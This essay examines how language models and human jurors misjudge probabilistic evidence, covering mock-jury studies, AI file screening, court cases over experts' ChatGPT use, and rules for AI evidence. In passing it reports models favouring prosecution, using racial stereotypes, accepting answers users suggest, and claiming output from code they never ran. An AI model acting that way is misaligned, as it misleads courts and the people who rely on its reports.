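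Pompedda, Santtila and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating firearm examiner testimony using large language models*, gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model returned a verdict and a probability that the defendant had fired the gun. In half of the trials it also read a cross-examination of the expert, and in half it read a critical report on forensic methods by a council of US presidential advisers. The study ran 200 trials for every combination, or 5,600 in all. GPT-4o convicted in 525 of them (9.4%), while 50% of the human jurors had convicted.

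Most of that gap comes from the added material, which the human jurors did not have. GPT-4o convicted in 4 of the 2,800 trials with the cross-examination and 1 of the 2,800 with the report, but in about 37% of the 1,400 trials with neither. The table lists these 1,400 trials separately from the overall figures.

| Examiner's conclusion | Human jurors who convicted | GPT-4o, all trials | GPT-4o, neither addition |
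|---|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Cannot be excluded | 39% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Simple identification | 61% | 12% | 49% |
| Identification "to a reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" | 55% | 19% | 73% |
| Identification, meaning "more likely than not" | 60% | 10% | 38% |
| Markings consistent, class characteristics in "complete agreement" | 55% | 6% | 24% |
| US Department of Justice wording | 62% | 19% | 76% |

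With two of the wordings, GPT-4o convicted more often than people did. Some American judges have made examiners use the phrase "ballistic certainty" to restrain their claims. People convicted about as often with this phrase as without it, but GPT-4o convicted much more often with it.

The probabilities are more informative than the verdicts. An inconclusive comparison provides little evidence about who fired the gun, so the ratings in that version should be close to the prior. They averaged 38% for people and 40% for GPT-4o, which is very high for a man whose only link to the robbery was a common type of pistol that he had with him two days later. After a simple identification, the averages rose to 69% and 62%. The odds increased by a factor of about 3.7 for people and 2.5 for GPT-4o.

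The advisers' report said that examiners might wrongly declare a match as often as once in 46 comparisons. Even at that rate, a match would have a likelihood ratio of 46 if examiners never missed a true one. Someone who began with 1,000 equally likely suspects would then reach a probability of about 4% after the match. People and GPT-4o therefore seem to have made the same two mistakes, starting with much too high a probability and then giving the match too little weight. This comparison is rough, because it uses average ratings, GPT-4o's averages include the trials with added material, and people who are unsure often answer near 50%, but it suggests that both neglected the base rate. The experiment can't show whether either committed the prosecutor's fallacy, because the testimony contained no match probability to transpose.

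On these figures, acquittal was the right verdict, but GPT-4o may not have reached it by weighing the evidence better. Its best result was in the inconclusive version, where it never convicted, while 21% of people did. The cross-examination also sensibly lowered GPT-4o's probabilities when the examiner had declared a match and raised them when he had found nothing conclusive.

The report, in contrast, lowered the probabilities in every version, including the inconclusive one, which had no match to doubt. This looks more like general caution than a better reading of the evidence. The prompt in those trials also described GPT-4o as an "expert juror", which may have contributed.

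Cross-examination did not consistently help the human jurors. In a second experiment with 1,260 people, Garrett and colleagues found that it made little difference to verdicts. Testimony from a defence expert may have more effect. Pompedda and colleagues cite a later study, Garrett, Gutierrez and Scurich's *The Impact of Defense Experts on Juror Perceptions of Firearms Examination Testimony*, in which people convicted less often after a defence expert challenged the prosecution's expert.

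### Higher guilt ratings and fewer convictions

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappala and colleagues, 2025) repeated a mock-jury experiment about sexual assault with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The models read an eight-page trial transcript in 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race, his job (dentist or landscaper), the number of accusers (one or five) and the delay before the report (5, 20 or 35 years). Over 2,304 trials, the models put the probability of guilt at 64% on average, compared with 59% for people in the original experiment. Yet the models convicted less often than people did, in 21% of trials compared with 49%.

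The models probably did demand more proof than people, as Sun and colleagues conclude, but this explains only part of the gap in conviction rates. The models' ratings also varied less, with standard deviations of 3 to 12 points, compared with 22 to 32 for people. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, people convicted at ratings of about 60% and above, and the models at about 70% and above. With a threshold of 70%, people would still have convicted about a third of the time, because more of their ratings were extreme. The higher threshold therefore accounts for about half the gap, and the narrower spread for most of the rest.

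A 70% threshold is also low by Günther's standard. It fits someone who thinks convicting an innocent person is only a little over twice as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The models were stricter than the jurors, but they still convicted people who, by their own estimates, had a substantial chance of being innocent.

The narrow spread is not necessarily a strength either. Claude's ratings had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across all 24 versions, so it barely distinguished the strongest case from the weakest. Asking one model the same question many times also measures chance variation in its answers, not disagreement between jurors with different life experiences.

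The number of accusers mattered most. Sun and colleagues say that defendants with five accusers were 18 times more likely to be found guilty than those with one, but 18 is an odds ratio. Given that 21% of all trials ended in conviction, it corresponds to conviction rates of about 3% with one accuser and 39% with five, which is roughly 12 times as high.

This need not be a fallacy, though they treat it as one that models share with people. Five women who have never met are much less likely to accuse an innocent man than a guilty one, so their accounts can be strong evidence, even if a court has reasons to exclude some of them. It would be an error to give five accusers the same weight if they had compared their stories. The experiment did not vary whether the accusers had done so, so it can't detect double counting.

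Like the human jurors, the models also convicted White defendants more often (odds ratio 1.58). Part of the difference was associated with higher ratings of White defendants as "typical" sex offenders, so the models may have been using a stereotype as a base rate. Jurors should not use a racial stereotype even if it is accurate, so this would be a fault whatever the right probability of guilt was.

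### Thresholds and the ability to tell guilty from innocent

Cases where it is known whether the defendant was guilty can be used to distinguish a high threshold for conviction from good judgment. A judge who raises the threshold convicts fewer guilty people as well as fewer innocent ones, while reading the evidence better reduces convictions of the innocent without letting more of the guilty go.

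In one test, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction*, compared three kinds of prompt for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. The model read descriptions of Chinese criminal cases, some of which earlier researchers had rewritten so that the defendant was innocent. The first prompt only asked for a verdict. The second made the model list the elements of the crime and then consider in turn whether there was an offence, whether it was unlawful and whether the defendant was responsible. The third added a second copy of the model, which argued for the defence at each stage.

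| Prompt | Guilty defendants convicted | Innocent defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30% | 30% |
| Structured | 96% | 53% |
| Structured, with a defence lawyer | 66% | 11% |

With the plain prompt, the model convicted few people, but it convicted the guilty and the innocent equally often. A model can therefore have a low conviction rate without being able to distinguish the guilty from the innocent.

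The structured prompt helped the model tell the two groups apart, and the defence lawyer then made it more reluctant to convict anyone. Psychologists use d′ (d-prime) to measure how well someone separates two groups, regardless of where they set the threshold. Guesswork gives a d′ of zero. The model's d′ was 1.68 without the lawyer and 1.66 with it, so almost the only effect of the lawyer was to raise the threshold for conviction. Jeong and Lee, who studied another set of cases, similarly describe the lawyer as a counterweight rather than something that improves the reasoning. A court might still want the lawyer, because wrongful convictions are worse than wrongful acquittals.

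They also tested commercial models on South Korean judgments. With the structured prompt, GPT-4.1 mini convicted 60% of the defendants whom the real courts had acquitted, and Gemini 2.5 Flash convicted 77%. Adding the defence lawyer lowered these rates only to 58% and 62%.

Some of these errors may come from the descriptions. Jeong and Lee point out that such texts are written from the prosecution's side. A model that treated every sentence as true could reason correctly and still give a guilty verdict. An acquittal means only that the court was not sure of guilt, so giving a high probability of guilt in such a case isn't always a mistake, although giving a guilty verdict is.

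### A lean towards prosecution

The same tendency can appear before trial. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, write more than 140,000 memos on whether to bring charges. They used 20 real police reports about shoplifting and drug offences, and a second version of each with a serious legal flaw, such as unconstitutional conduct by the police. They varied the suspect's race and name, the amount of background in the prompt, and whether the model was assisting a prosecutor or a defence lawyer.

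Pulvino and colleagues had expected racial bias but found no significant difference between Black and White suspects. Instead, the model recommended prosecution almost regardless of the facts, even when the evidence was thin, the police had broken the law, or the model was supposed to be helping the defence. They call this a prosecutorial default bias and suggest it may come from training text in which the prosecution's view dominates, since most American convictions follow a guilty plea and leave no record of a contested trial.

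Each memo came with a score from 0 to 10 for how certain the model was that the prosecutor should file charges. The score doesn't measure the probability of guilt, because a prosecutor can reasonably charge someone on less evidence than a jury needs to convict. Some of the flaws also don't affect that probability. If police find drugs in an illegal search, the suspect is just as likely to have had them, but a court may refuse to hear the evidence. A model that ignores the illegal search makes a legal mistake, while one that ignores signs that the police arrested the wrong person misjudges the evidence, because those signs make guilt less probable.

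A bias towards one side and the prosecutor's fallacy also have different effects when the rest of the case changes. In the earlier example of the worker with clay on his boots, clay is found on 50% of guilty and 20% of innocent workers. Suppose one model calculates correctly but then always triples the odds of guilt, while another commits the prosecutor's fallacy.

| Prior probability of guilt | Correct answer | Lean that triples the odds | Prosecutor's fallacy |
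|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 45% | 80% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 83% | 80% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | 80% |

The leaning model always overestimates the probability that the worker is guilty, but its answer rises and falls with the prior. The fallacy gives 80% whatever the prior is, which is much too high in the first row and too low in the last. If a study finds that a model is harsh on average, the model could be making either error, or it could just have a low threshold for deciding against the accused. Telling these explanations apart requires a probability of guilt from the model and versions of the case with different priors, and the memos provide neither.

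### What defendants say

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on JuryBench, a benchmark of 500 invented and deliberately debatable criminal cases. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Twenty models played jurors with assigned backgrounds and political views. They made 432,000 decisions, choosing between "not guilty" and a list of charges, with and without a statement by the defendant.

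The statement left between 68% and 86% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the model. It made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average, usually by a small amount. On a severity scale from 0 to 15, the effects ranged from 0.55 points more lenient for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.59 points harsher for Qwen3. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission, or found that the statement contradicted other evidence.

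Wu compares the unchanged verdicts with research suggesting that most jurors make up their minds early in a trial. The comparison is weak, because a model that judges the two versions separately doesn't carry a first impression from one to the other. A statement may not have been enough to change the verdict.

Under the law of total probability, jurors who haven't yet heard a defendant's statement can't expect it to make them surer of guilt on average. If some statements would raise the probability of guilt, others must lower it. Fifteen models became harsher on average after the statement, so they may have broken this rule. JuryBench can't confirm this, because the severity of a verdict is not a probability and GPT-5.4 may have written less convincing statements than the models would have expected.

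Simulated jurors with conservative views were harsher than liberal ones, and most models were more lenient when the defendant's background suited the juror's politics. Because the prompts assigned those views, the results show how the models portray people who hold them, not how the models would weigh the evidence without an assigned role.

### Evidence on both sides

Judging a whole case also means taking account of the evidence against one's conclusion. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested this with fact-checking instead of criminal cases. Models listed the evidence for and against a claim and then gave a verdict. When the right verdict was that the evidence conflicted, GPT-5.6 Terra took a side 27 times, and in 18 of those cases its own list included evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 took a side 33 times, and its list included evidence for the other side in 23 of those cases.

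According to the reference answers, neither side should have won here, though taking a side despite contrary evidence can be right when one strong item outweighs several weak ones. A model that wrongly took a side on a case file might list an alibi correctly and then give it no weight in its conclusion. Someone who checked only that the summary was complete would miss the problem.

An investigator has to decide which evidence to look for as well as how to weigh it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines confirmation bias when models form a hypothesis and choose their own tests of it, but it does not use criminal cases. The legal studies closest to fact-finding test other tasks. In *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark for court work, models explain what a piece of evidence is supposed to prove, but not how strongly it does so. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*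 (2026), 20 model set-ups read legal arguments and name the party that should win.

### Imitating jurors and reasoning correctly

Some researchers want a model that predicts what jurors will think, and others want one that weighs evidence properly. Harrington and Stillwell (2026) pursued the first aim in *Michael Scott Is Not a Juror*. The title refers to an early attempt in which a model asked to invent a juror produced Michael Scott, the manager in the television comedy *The Office*. They had hundreds of people rate four confessions, based on US Supreme Court cases, from 0 to 10 for how incriminating they were. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 then rated the confessions in the role of each participant, given that person's sex, ethnicity, politics, income and education.

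On average, GPT-4.1 missed the participant's rating by 2.52 points, Gemini by 2.93 and Claude by 3.36. Harrington and Stillwell compare these errors with a human figure of 2.03 and conclude that all three models did meaningfully worse than people. That figure is the average distance between a participant's rating and the group's mean, so it measures how much people disagreed. A program could match it by giving the group's mean every time, without imitating any individual participant.

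A fairer test is whether a model predicts a juror's rating better than another juror's rating does. If the ratings were spread evenly or in a bell curve, two randomly chosen jurors would differ by about 2.7 to 2.9 points. By that standard, GPT-4.1 did slightly better than a random juror, Gemini did about as well, and Claude did worse.

Claude's ratings were 2.34 points lower than people's on average, and Gemini's were 0.81 points higher. Both differences are errors if the aim is to predict jurors, but Claude may have judged the confessions correctly and the jurors may have been too easily impressed. There is no known correct rating to compare them with, so the experiment can't be used to detect any of the errors in probability.

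The aims of imitating jurors and judging well conflict wherever jurors reason badly. A model that perfectly imitated the participants in Thompson and Newman's DNA experiment would accept a false statement about the match 75% of the time when the expert gave a random match probability. One that perfectly imitated the jurors in the firearm case would convict one defendant in five after an inconclusive test. GPT-4o never convicted in that version of the case, so it imitated jurors less accurately but reached better verdicts.

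Harrington and Stillwell matched their participants' answers more closely by training an open model on them. If those answers contained the prosecutor's fallacy, the model would learn it. This might help a trial lawyer prepare an expert witness by showing how a jury is likely to misunderstand the testimony. Harrington and Stillwell also hope that such models could help judges apply legal standards, which often refer to what a "reasonable juror" would conclude. That use could mislead judges, because if most jurors take a one-in-a-million match to mean a one-in-a-million chance of innocence, a model that predicts their answers accurately will present that mistake as the reasonable conclusion.

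## How a model's error can reach a verdict

A language model can affect a verdict through the material that police, lawyers, experts and judges use it to find, shorten or draft. The fact-finder who relies on that material may never learn that a model was involved. The best-known court disputes over these uses in 2025 and 2026 were about invented sources, missing records and slanted prompts, so the table shows where a probability error could enter, not where one is known to have decided a case.

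| Use of the model | Error that could enter | Who might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching files | Reading the tool's accuracy as the chance that a flag is right | The investigator who opens the file |
| Summarising files | Counting one witness's claim several times | A lawyer who has the original documents |
| Drafting an expert's report | Transposing a match probability, or arguing for a conclusion chosen in advance | The other side's expert |
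| Drafting charges | Ignoring a low prior | A senior prosecutor or the defence |
| Helping a judge prepare | Inverting an expert's sentence in a summary | An appeal court, if the sentence appears in the judge's reasons |

### Searching files

Suppose investigators search 100,000 files for evidence of fraud, and 100 of the files contain it. A model flags all 100, but also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900, which is 999 files. Only 100 of the 1,099 flags, or about 9%, are correct. Kucharski gives almost the same example in *Small hallucinations, big problems*, where a model scans news reports for a rare event and about ten in eleven of its flags are false.

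The model classified 99% of the files correctly, so its supplier could truthfully call it 99% accurate. Anyone who concludes that a person with a flagged file is 99% likely to be guilty commits the prosecutor's fallacy, with the model's false-alarm rate in place of the random match probability. The model flags 1% of the files that contain nothing relevant, but 91% of the files it flags contain nothing relevant. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure here because a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of the files.

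The same model does much better when the thing it is looking for is common:

| Files that contain the evidence | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

A supplier that tests its tool on a collection in which a tenth of the files are relevant could therefore honestly report that 92% of its flags are correct. A police force using the same tool on real cases could find that only 1% of them are.

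A flag is still useful because it has a likelihood ratio of 100, and the investigators can read 1,099 files instead of 100,000 without missing anything. Dismissing a flag because most flags are wrong would be the defence attorney's fallacy. A flag is dangerous when someone acts on it without opening the file, or opens the file already convinced that it must contain something. Kucharski adds that checking can use up the time saved if people search for many rare things at once.

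Having a second model check the flags helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first model's. Suppose the second model also finds every relevant file. If its errors are independent and it wrongly passes 1% of the false flags, about 10 of the 999 false flags remain, and 91% of the remaining flags are correct. If it repeats half of the first model's mistakes, about 500 false flags remain, and only 17% of the remaining flags are correct.

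The same arithmetic applies to software that looks for faked evidence. If fakes are rare, even a good detector would produce many false alarms. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) mentions a survey of American federal judges in which only fifteen reported having dealt with deepfakes. A Canadian team is building a free tool to help courts flag material that AI may have generated or altered. According to EconoTimes' *Grossman Says Court AI Tool Failed to Produce Useful Results*, the tool combines several detection methods, but their answers were too inconsistent to guide users in two real-world attempts, although laboratory results had been more encouraging.

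### Choosing an expert's documents

The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, is suing Shell companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. Its expert, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, testified that she had used AI "as a sieve" to find documents potentially relevant to a particular question. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that the model was GPT-4o and that a computational scientist on her team ran the searches between March and July 2025.

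In May 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the foundation to disclose the prompts. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal decision to treat an expert's prompts as part of her method. According to E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*, the foundation objected that the order covered prompts that no longer existed. District Judge Vernon Oliver suspended the order while he reviewed it, then upheld it in full in November. He added that prompts used to choose which documents an expert reads are part of the basis for her opinions, and federal rules require her report to disclose that basis. The foundation has until 18 December 2026 to comply, though it had told Shell in 2025 that nobody stored the experimental prompts.

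The dispute is about disclosure, and nobody has shown that the searches distorted Oreskes's conclusions. But a search could distort an expert's conclusions. Suppose an innocent company has 200,000 documents, and one in 10,000 sounds incriminating by chance. A model asked to find incriminating documents would collect about 20 of them. An expert who read only those 20 might think that an innocent company would rarely have so many, when one of that size would almost certainly have around that many. To weigh the 20 documents, the expert has to know how many the model searched and what it was asked to find.

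The prompts would show what the model was instructed to find, but someone would have to read samples of the flagged and unflagged documents to estimate how many relevant ones it missed and how many harmless ones it flagged.

### The expert who used ChatGPT to defend 3M

The clearest example of a model shaping an expert's report is from a trial in Houston, Texas. In January 2020, a gas explosion at the Watson Grinding factory killed three people. Survivors sued several companies, including 3M, which had maintained the gas detection system. 3M hired an engineer, Josh Autenrieth, to write an independent report. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026) gives his fee as $90,000 for 30 pages.

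A lawyer for the survivors noticed that a five-page document called a "citation overlay" looked AI-generated. The lawyers paused Autenrieth's pre-trial questioning for three hours while he retrieved his ChatGPT logs, which ran to 350 pages. He had asked ChatGPT to defend 3M's standard of care and to "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion", a request quoted in 404 Media's *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*. He had also uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked what he was looking at. The survivors' lawyers said that ChatGPT had written more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. Irish Legal News reports that Autenrieth admitted in court that ChatGPT had produced most of it but stood by his credentials.

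3M tried to disqualify its own expert, and the survivors' lawyers then called him to the stand. In August 2026 the jury found 3M 30% responsible and awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026) by Arnold & Itkin, the survivors' law firm. 3M plans to appeal. The verdict did not settle whether ChatGPT's analysis was sound. Nor can anyone say that the prompts decided the verdict, because juries have disagreed about 3M's responsibility for the explosion. *Jury Says 3M Not Liable In Texas Explosion* (Martínez, 2026) reports that another Houston jury cleared the company in May, while Plagiarism Today mentions two other verdicts that found it partly responsible.

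The likelihood ratio explains what was wrong with Autenrieth's prompt, although nobody accused him of the prosecutor's fallacy. A model told to show that 3M was 0% at fault would probably write a report saying so whether or not 3M was at fault. The conclusion is about equally probable under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it should not change anyone's mind. Individual facts in the report, such as a gas sensor reading, could still be good evidence. But a juror who heard only the conclusion, from a witness with engineering credentials, could not tell how weak it was as evidence.

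Asking a model to confirm a finished opinion carries a smaller version of this risk. A federal court in New York admitted testimony from an expert who, after writing his report, had asked ChatGPT about ways to secure an axe's head to its handle. According to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Expert’s Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*, the court reasoned that he had not relied on ChatGPT in forming his opinion. That is a sensible reason to admit the testimony, but a jury that treated the model's agreement as a second opinion could count the same evidence twice, since models tend to accept answers that a user suggests and may have learned from the same sources as the expert.

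Courts have more experience with invented references. Dyer, Karim and Park (2025), in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion*, describe penalties from a mild rebuke to exclusion of the expert's opinions. In one ruling quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a judge declined to exclude an expert whose AI tool had invented sources and left the matter to cross-examination, because the opinions otherwise rested on reliable methods. An opponent can expose an invented article by searching for it, but a transposed match probability is harder to spot because the laboratory report exists, the number is correct and only the sentence interpreting it is wrong.

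### Police reports, charges and a judge's preparation

Some American police forces use Axon's Draft One to draft reports from body-camera audio. A draft might present a witness's claim as fact, and the claim could then appear in a later summary as two pieces of evidence. California passed a law in October 2025 that requires police to disclose when AI has drafted a report and to keep the first draft. A defence lawyer with enough time could compare that draft with the recording.

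A model that drafts charges would work from these reports. One concern is that GPT-3.5, although now very old, recommended prosecution almost regardless of the facts in the experiment. Another is that neither a model nor a human reader can set a sensible prior if the prosecutor's file records that software matched the suspect but omits how many people were in the database. Errors at this stage may also escape scrutiny at trial. A defendant might plead guilty because a "99% accurate" match made the case look hopeless, and no expert would have to defend the figure.

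Judges have begun to use models for preparation. In *Judges On AI*, Albright, a federal judge in Texas, discusses using them to organise material for hearings and opinions, which would leave judges more time for contested issues. In Britain, the tax judge Christopher McNall disclosed in *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025) that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the documents in a procedural dispute. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft, had checked their accuracy, and had not used AI for legal research.

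That was a low-risk use, since the dispute was about disclosing documents and a judge who states how he used a model lets the parties object. The risk is greater in a criminal case with scientific evidence. A model's summary could turn an expert's correct statement into the prosecutor's fallacy, and the judge could repeat it to the jury, as the judge in *Keir* did with the prosecution's version. The error in *Keir* was discovered because the judge made it aloud and a higher court read the record. If the same error influenced a judge's view of the case but never appeared in a ruling, the parties would have nothing to appeal.

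### Whether people notice a machine's mistakes

All these safeguards depend on someone who checks the output and is willing to disagree with it. Fingerprint work is a close comparison, because examiners have long used computers that search a database and return a ranked list of candidates. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, inserted 3,680 such lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the true match. The examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the true match was further down. The position of the true match also affected how often they missed it.

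A print's rank in a computer's list can be legitimate evidence if the ordering is informative, but it should not affect an examiner's judgment of whether two prints look alike. An examiner who lets the rank influence the comparison, and then reports the comparison as a separate finding, gives the rank too much weight. The same could happen when an investigator reads a file that a model has flagged.

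*Automation Bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed studies of software that advises doctors and found that incorrect advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% in relative terms, so a 20% risk would become about 25%. Doctors therefore often overruled the software, but not often enough to cancel the effect of its incorrect advice.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. The tasks included questions from the American law school entrance test.

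These experiments did not involve judges or jurors, and they predate today's models, whose explanations are much more fluent. They still give reason to doubt that an explanation would expose a transposed conditional, because the explanation can be clear and accurate until the sentence that makes the error. Many people accept such a sentence even when it doesn't come from a machine. In the 3M case, the lawyer became suspicious because a document looked machine-written. As models write more like experts, people will notice fewer errors that way.

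### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act classes two relevant uses of AI as high-risk: helping law enforcement authorities evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations and prosecutions, and helping judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts. The obligations for these systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* lists law enforcement among the areas affected.

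Once the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, suppliers will have to state a system's accuracy, and the people overseeing it will have to be able to recognise the temptation to over-rely on it. Disclosing accuracy could expose a tool with a high error rate. But the supplier of the file-screening model could comply by truthfully stating an accuracy of 99%, and an officer could still misread that figure. The Act also exempts some systems that only perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, so a supplier may argue that a tool for organising files is not high-risk.

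In the United States, federal judges consider whether an expert's methods are reliable under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same standards to AI output that a party offers without an expert, such as a report printed by a technician who doesn't know how the program works. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reviewed public comments in May 2026 and decided not to advance the rule. The committee's redraft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and would require notice to the other side.

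The American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Department of Justice thought Rule 702 already covered the problem. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* records other objections, including that the proposed rule might apply to routine evidence such as location data, and that the cost of experts would favour wealthy litigants.

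The rule is unlikely to take effect soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that it was more than three years away at the earliest. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether it needed the rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* later described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

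Even if judges adopted Rule 707, it would prevent only some probability errors. Under the draft's explanatory note, a party could establish reliability with validation tests that show "a low rate of error". One per cent sounds low, but at that rate 91% of the flags in the screening example are wrong. Courts should also ask, according to the note, whether the tests resembled the case at hand, and a judge who understood base rates could use that to ask how common the thing sought was in the tests and in the case. But the rule governs what evidence a jury may hear, and it would not stop a lawyer from presenting a sound tool's 1% false-alarm rate as a 1% chance of innocence. The note's only safeguard against that is a suggested warning to jurors that machines make errors, which doesn't explain how to interpret the error rate.

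Guidance for judges in England and Wales, revised in October 2025, says AI can be useful for summarising long texts but advises against using it for legal research or analysis. It warns of invented and biased material and holds judges personally responsible for whatever they issue. EconoTimes also reports that Singapore's chief justice, Sundaresh Menon, has called for human responsibility in judicial decisions. Personal responsibility gives judges a reason to compare a summary with the original report, but it does not help a judge who cannot tell the expert's correct sentence from the transposed one.

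Courts also know little about how well particular models perform on court work. In *An AI Playground for the Courts*, Daniel Ho and Martin (2026) argue that judges lack satisfactory options for using AI, and propose a secure environment, controlled by the judiciary, for testing leading models. It would be well suited to testing whether a model inverts the conditional probability in an expert's statement, because judges could use realistic case files without sending them to an outside company.

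### Why a court might still want a model

People made these probability errors long before language models existed, and banning models would not stop them. The relevant comparison is between a person working alone and the same person working with a model. The evidence on over-reliance shows that working with a model adds a distinct source of error, but not whether it leads to more errors overall.

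A strong model in reasoning mode can usually do the arithmetic that most jurors and lawyers get wrong, provided it has the numbers. A defence lawyer who cannot afford a statistician could ask such a model to check every sentence containing a probability in an expert's report. A false flag would take a few minutes to read, while a correct one could prevent a wrongful conviction. The lawyer could therefore reasonably accept many false flags, though the same rate would be intolerable in a tool that named suspects.

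## Checking and guarding a model's assessment of evidence

A model's mistakes are easier to find if it works through the evidence in fixed steps and writes down the result of each. Research supports several of the steps below, but not the sequence as a whole.

Suppose somebody breaks the back window of a pharmacy at two in the morning and steals the cash. The police suspect a man who lives two streets away and owns a red rucksack. Their file contains six documents. The percentages are guesses, as many would be in a real case.

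| Document | Original source | Probability if the suspect did it | Probability if somebody else did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour's statement: the burglar had a red rucksack | Neighbour | 56% | 9% |
| Taxi driver's statement: the burglar had a red rucksack | Taxi driver | 56% | 9% |
| Police summary: the burglar had a red rucksack | Neighbour | already counted | already counted |
| Laboratory report: glass on the suspect's jacket matches the window | Laboratory | 50% | 5% |
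| Phone record: the suspect's phone was in the area all night | Phone company | used in the prior | used in the prior |
| Flatmate's statement: the suspect was at home | Flatmate | 30% | 60% |

### Eight steps

1. State the rival hypotheses. Here, either the suspect broke in, or somebody else did and the suspect had no part in it. A model may leave the second hypothesis so vague that it hides innocent explanations. If the suspect repairs windows for a living, for example, he could easily have glass on his jacket without having broken in. A warning sign is a low probability for innocent glass with no mention of his job or movements.

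2. List every claim with its original source. The police summary repeats what the neighbour said, so it is not a third sighting. If the model has missed this, its list will probably give "police summary" as the source. A source should be a person who saw something or an instrument that measured it.

3. Ask for the probability of each item under both hypotheses. A model may answer the reverse question, which is how probable each hypothesis is given the item. Its two figures will then add up to 100%, because one of the hypotheses must be true. The probabilities of an item under two hypotheses can have any total from 0% to 200%, so a list in which every row adds up to 100% is suspicious.

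4. Mark which items depend on one another. Each rucksack statement has a likelihood ratio of about 6. The witnesses never spoke to each other, so a model might multiply the two ratios and get 37. But both witnesses saw the same rucksack. If another burglar happened to carry a red one, both would probably report it, and a single coincidence would make both statements fit the suspect. The correct ratio for the pair is about 11. The visible sign of this error is a string of multiplied ratios with no reason for treating the items as independent.

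5. Compute the result with code. The combined ratio is 11.4 × 10 × 0.5, or about 57. Since models sometimes report the output of a program they never ran, the record should include the code and its output, and somebody should run it again. A total of about 1,100 would show that the model had counted the rucksack as three independent sightings.

6. Vary the prior. Suppose 200 other people in the neighbourhood could have done it, and each was as likely as the suspect before the other evidence. The posterior odds are 57 to 200, a probability of 22%. The phone record helps to place the suspect in this group, so it should not count again. A single percentage with no number of possible burglars behind it is a warning sign, and 98% would mean that the model had started from even odds.

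7. Write the conclusion as a likelihood ratio: "Taken together, this evidence is about 57 times more probable if the suspect broke in than if somebody else did." The assumptions should accompany the sentence. A figure such as 56.8 suggests that the model has forgotten that its inputs were guesses.

8. Check the sentence for transposition. The transposed version is "The suspect is 57 times more likely to have broken in than not." A quick test is to imagine 1,000 other possible burglars instead of 200. The correct sentence would still be true, whereas any sentence about how likely the suspect is to be guilty would have to change. This check is needed again whenever somebody shortens or rewrites the conclusion, as the lawyers did in *Keir*.

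The sixth step can also vary the least certain likelihood. The table shows the probability of guilt for different numbers of possible burglars and different probabilities of finding matching glass on an innocent person:

| Other possible burglars | Innocent glass 2% | Innocent glass 5% | Innocent glass 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 74% | 53% | 36% |
| 200 | 42% | 22% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 12% | 5% | 3% |

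None of these inputs would justify a conviction, because all nine results are below 91%, Günther's threshold if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

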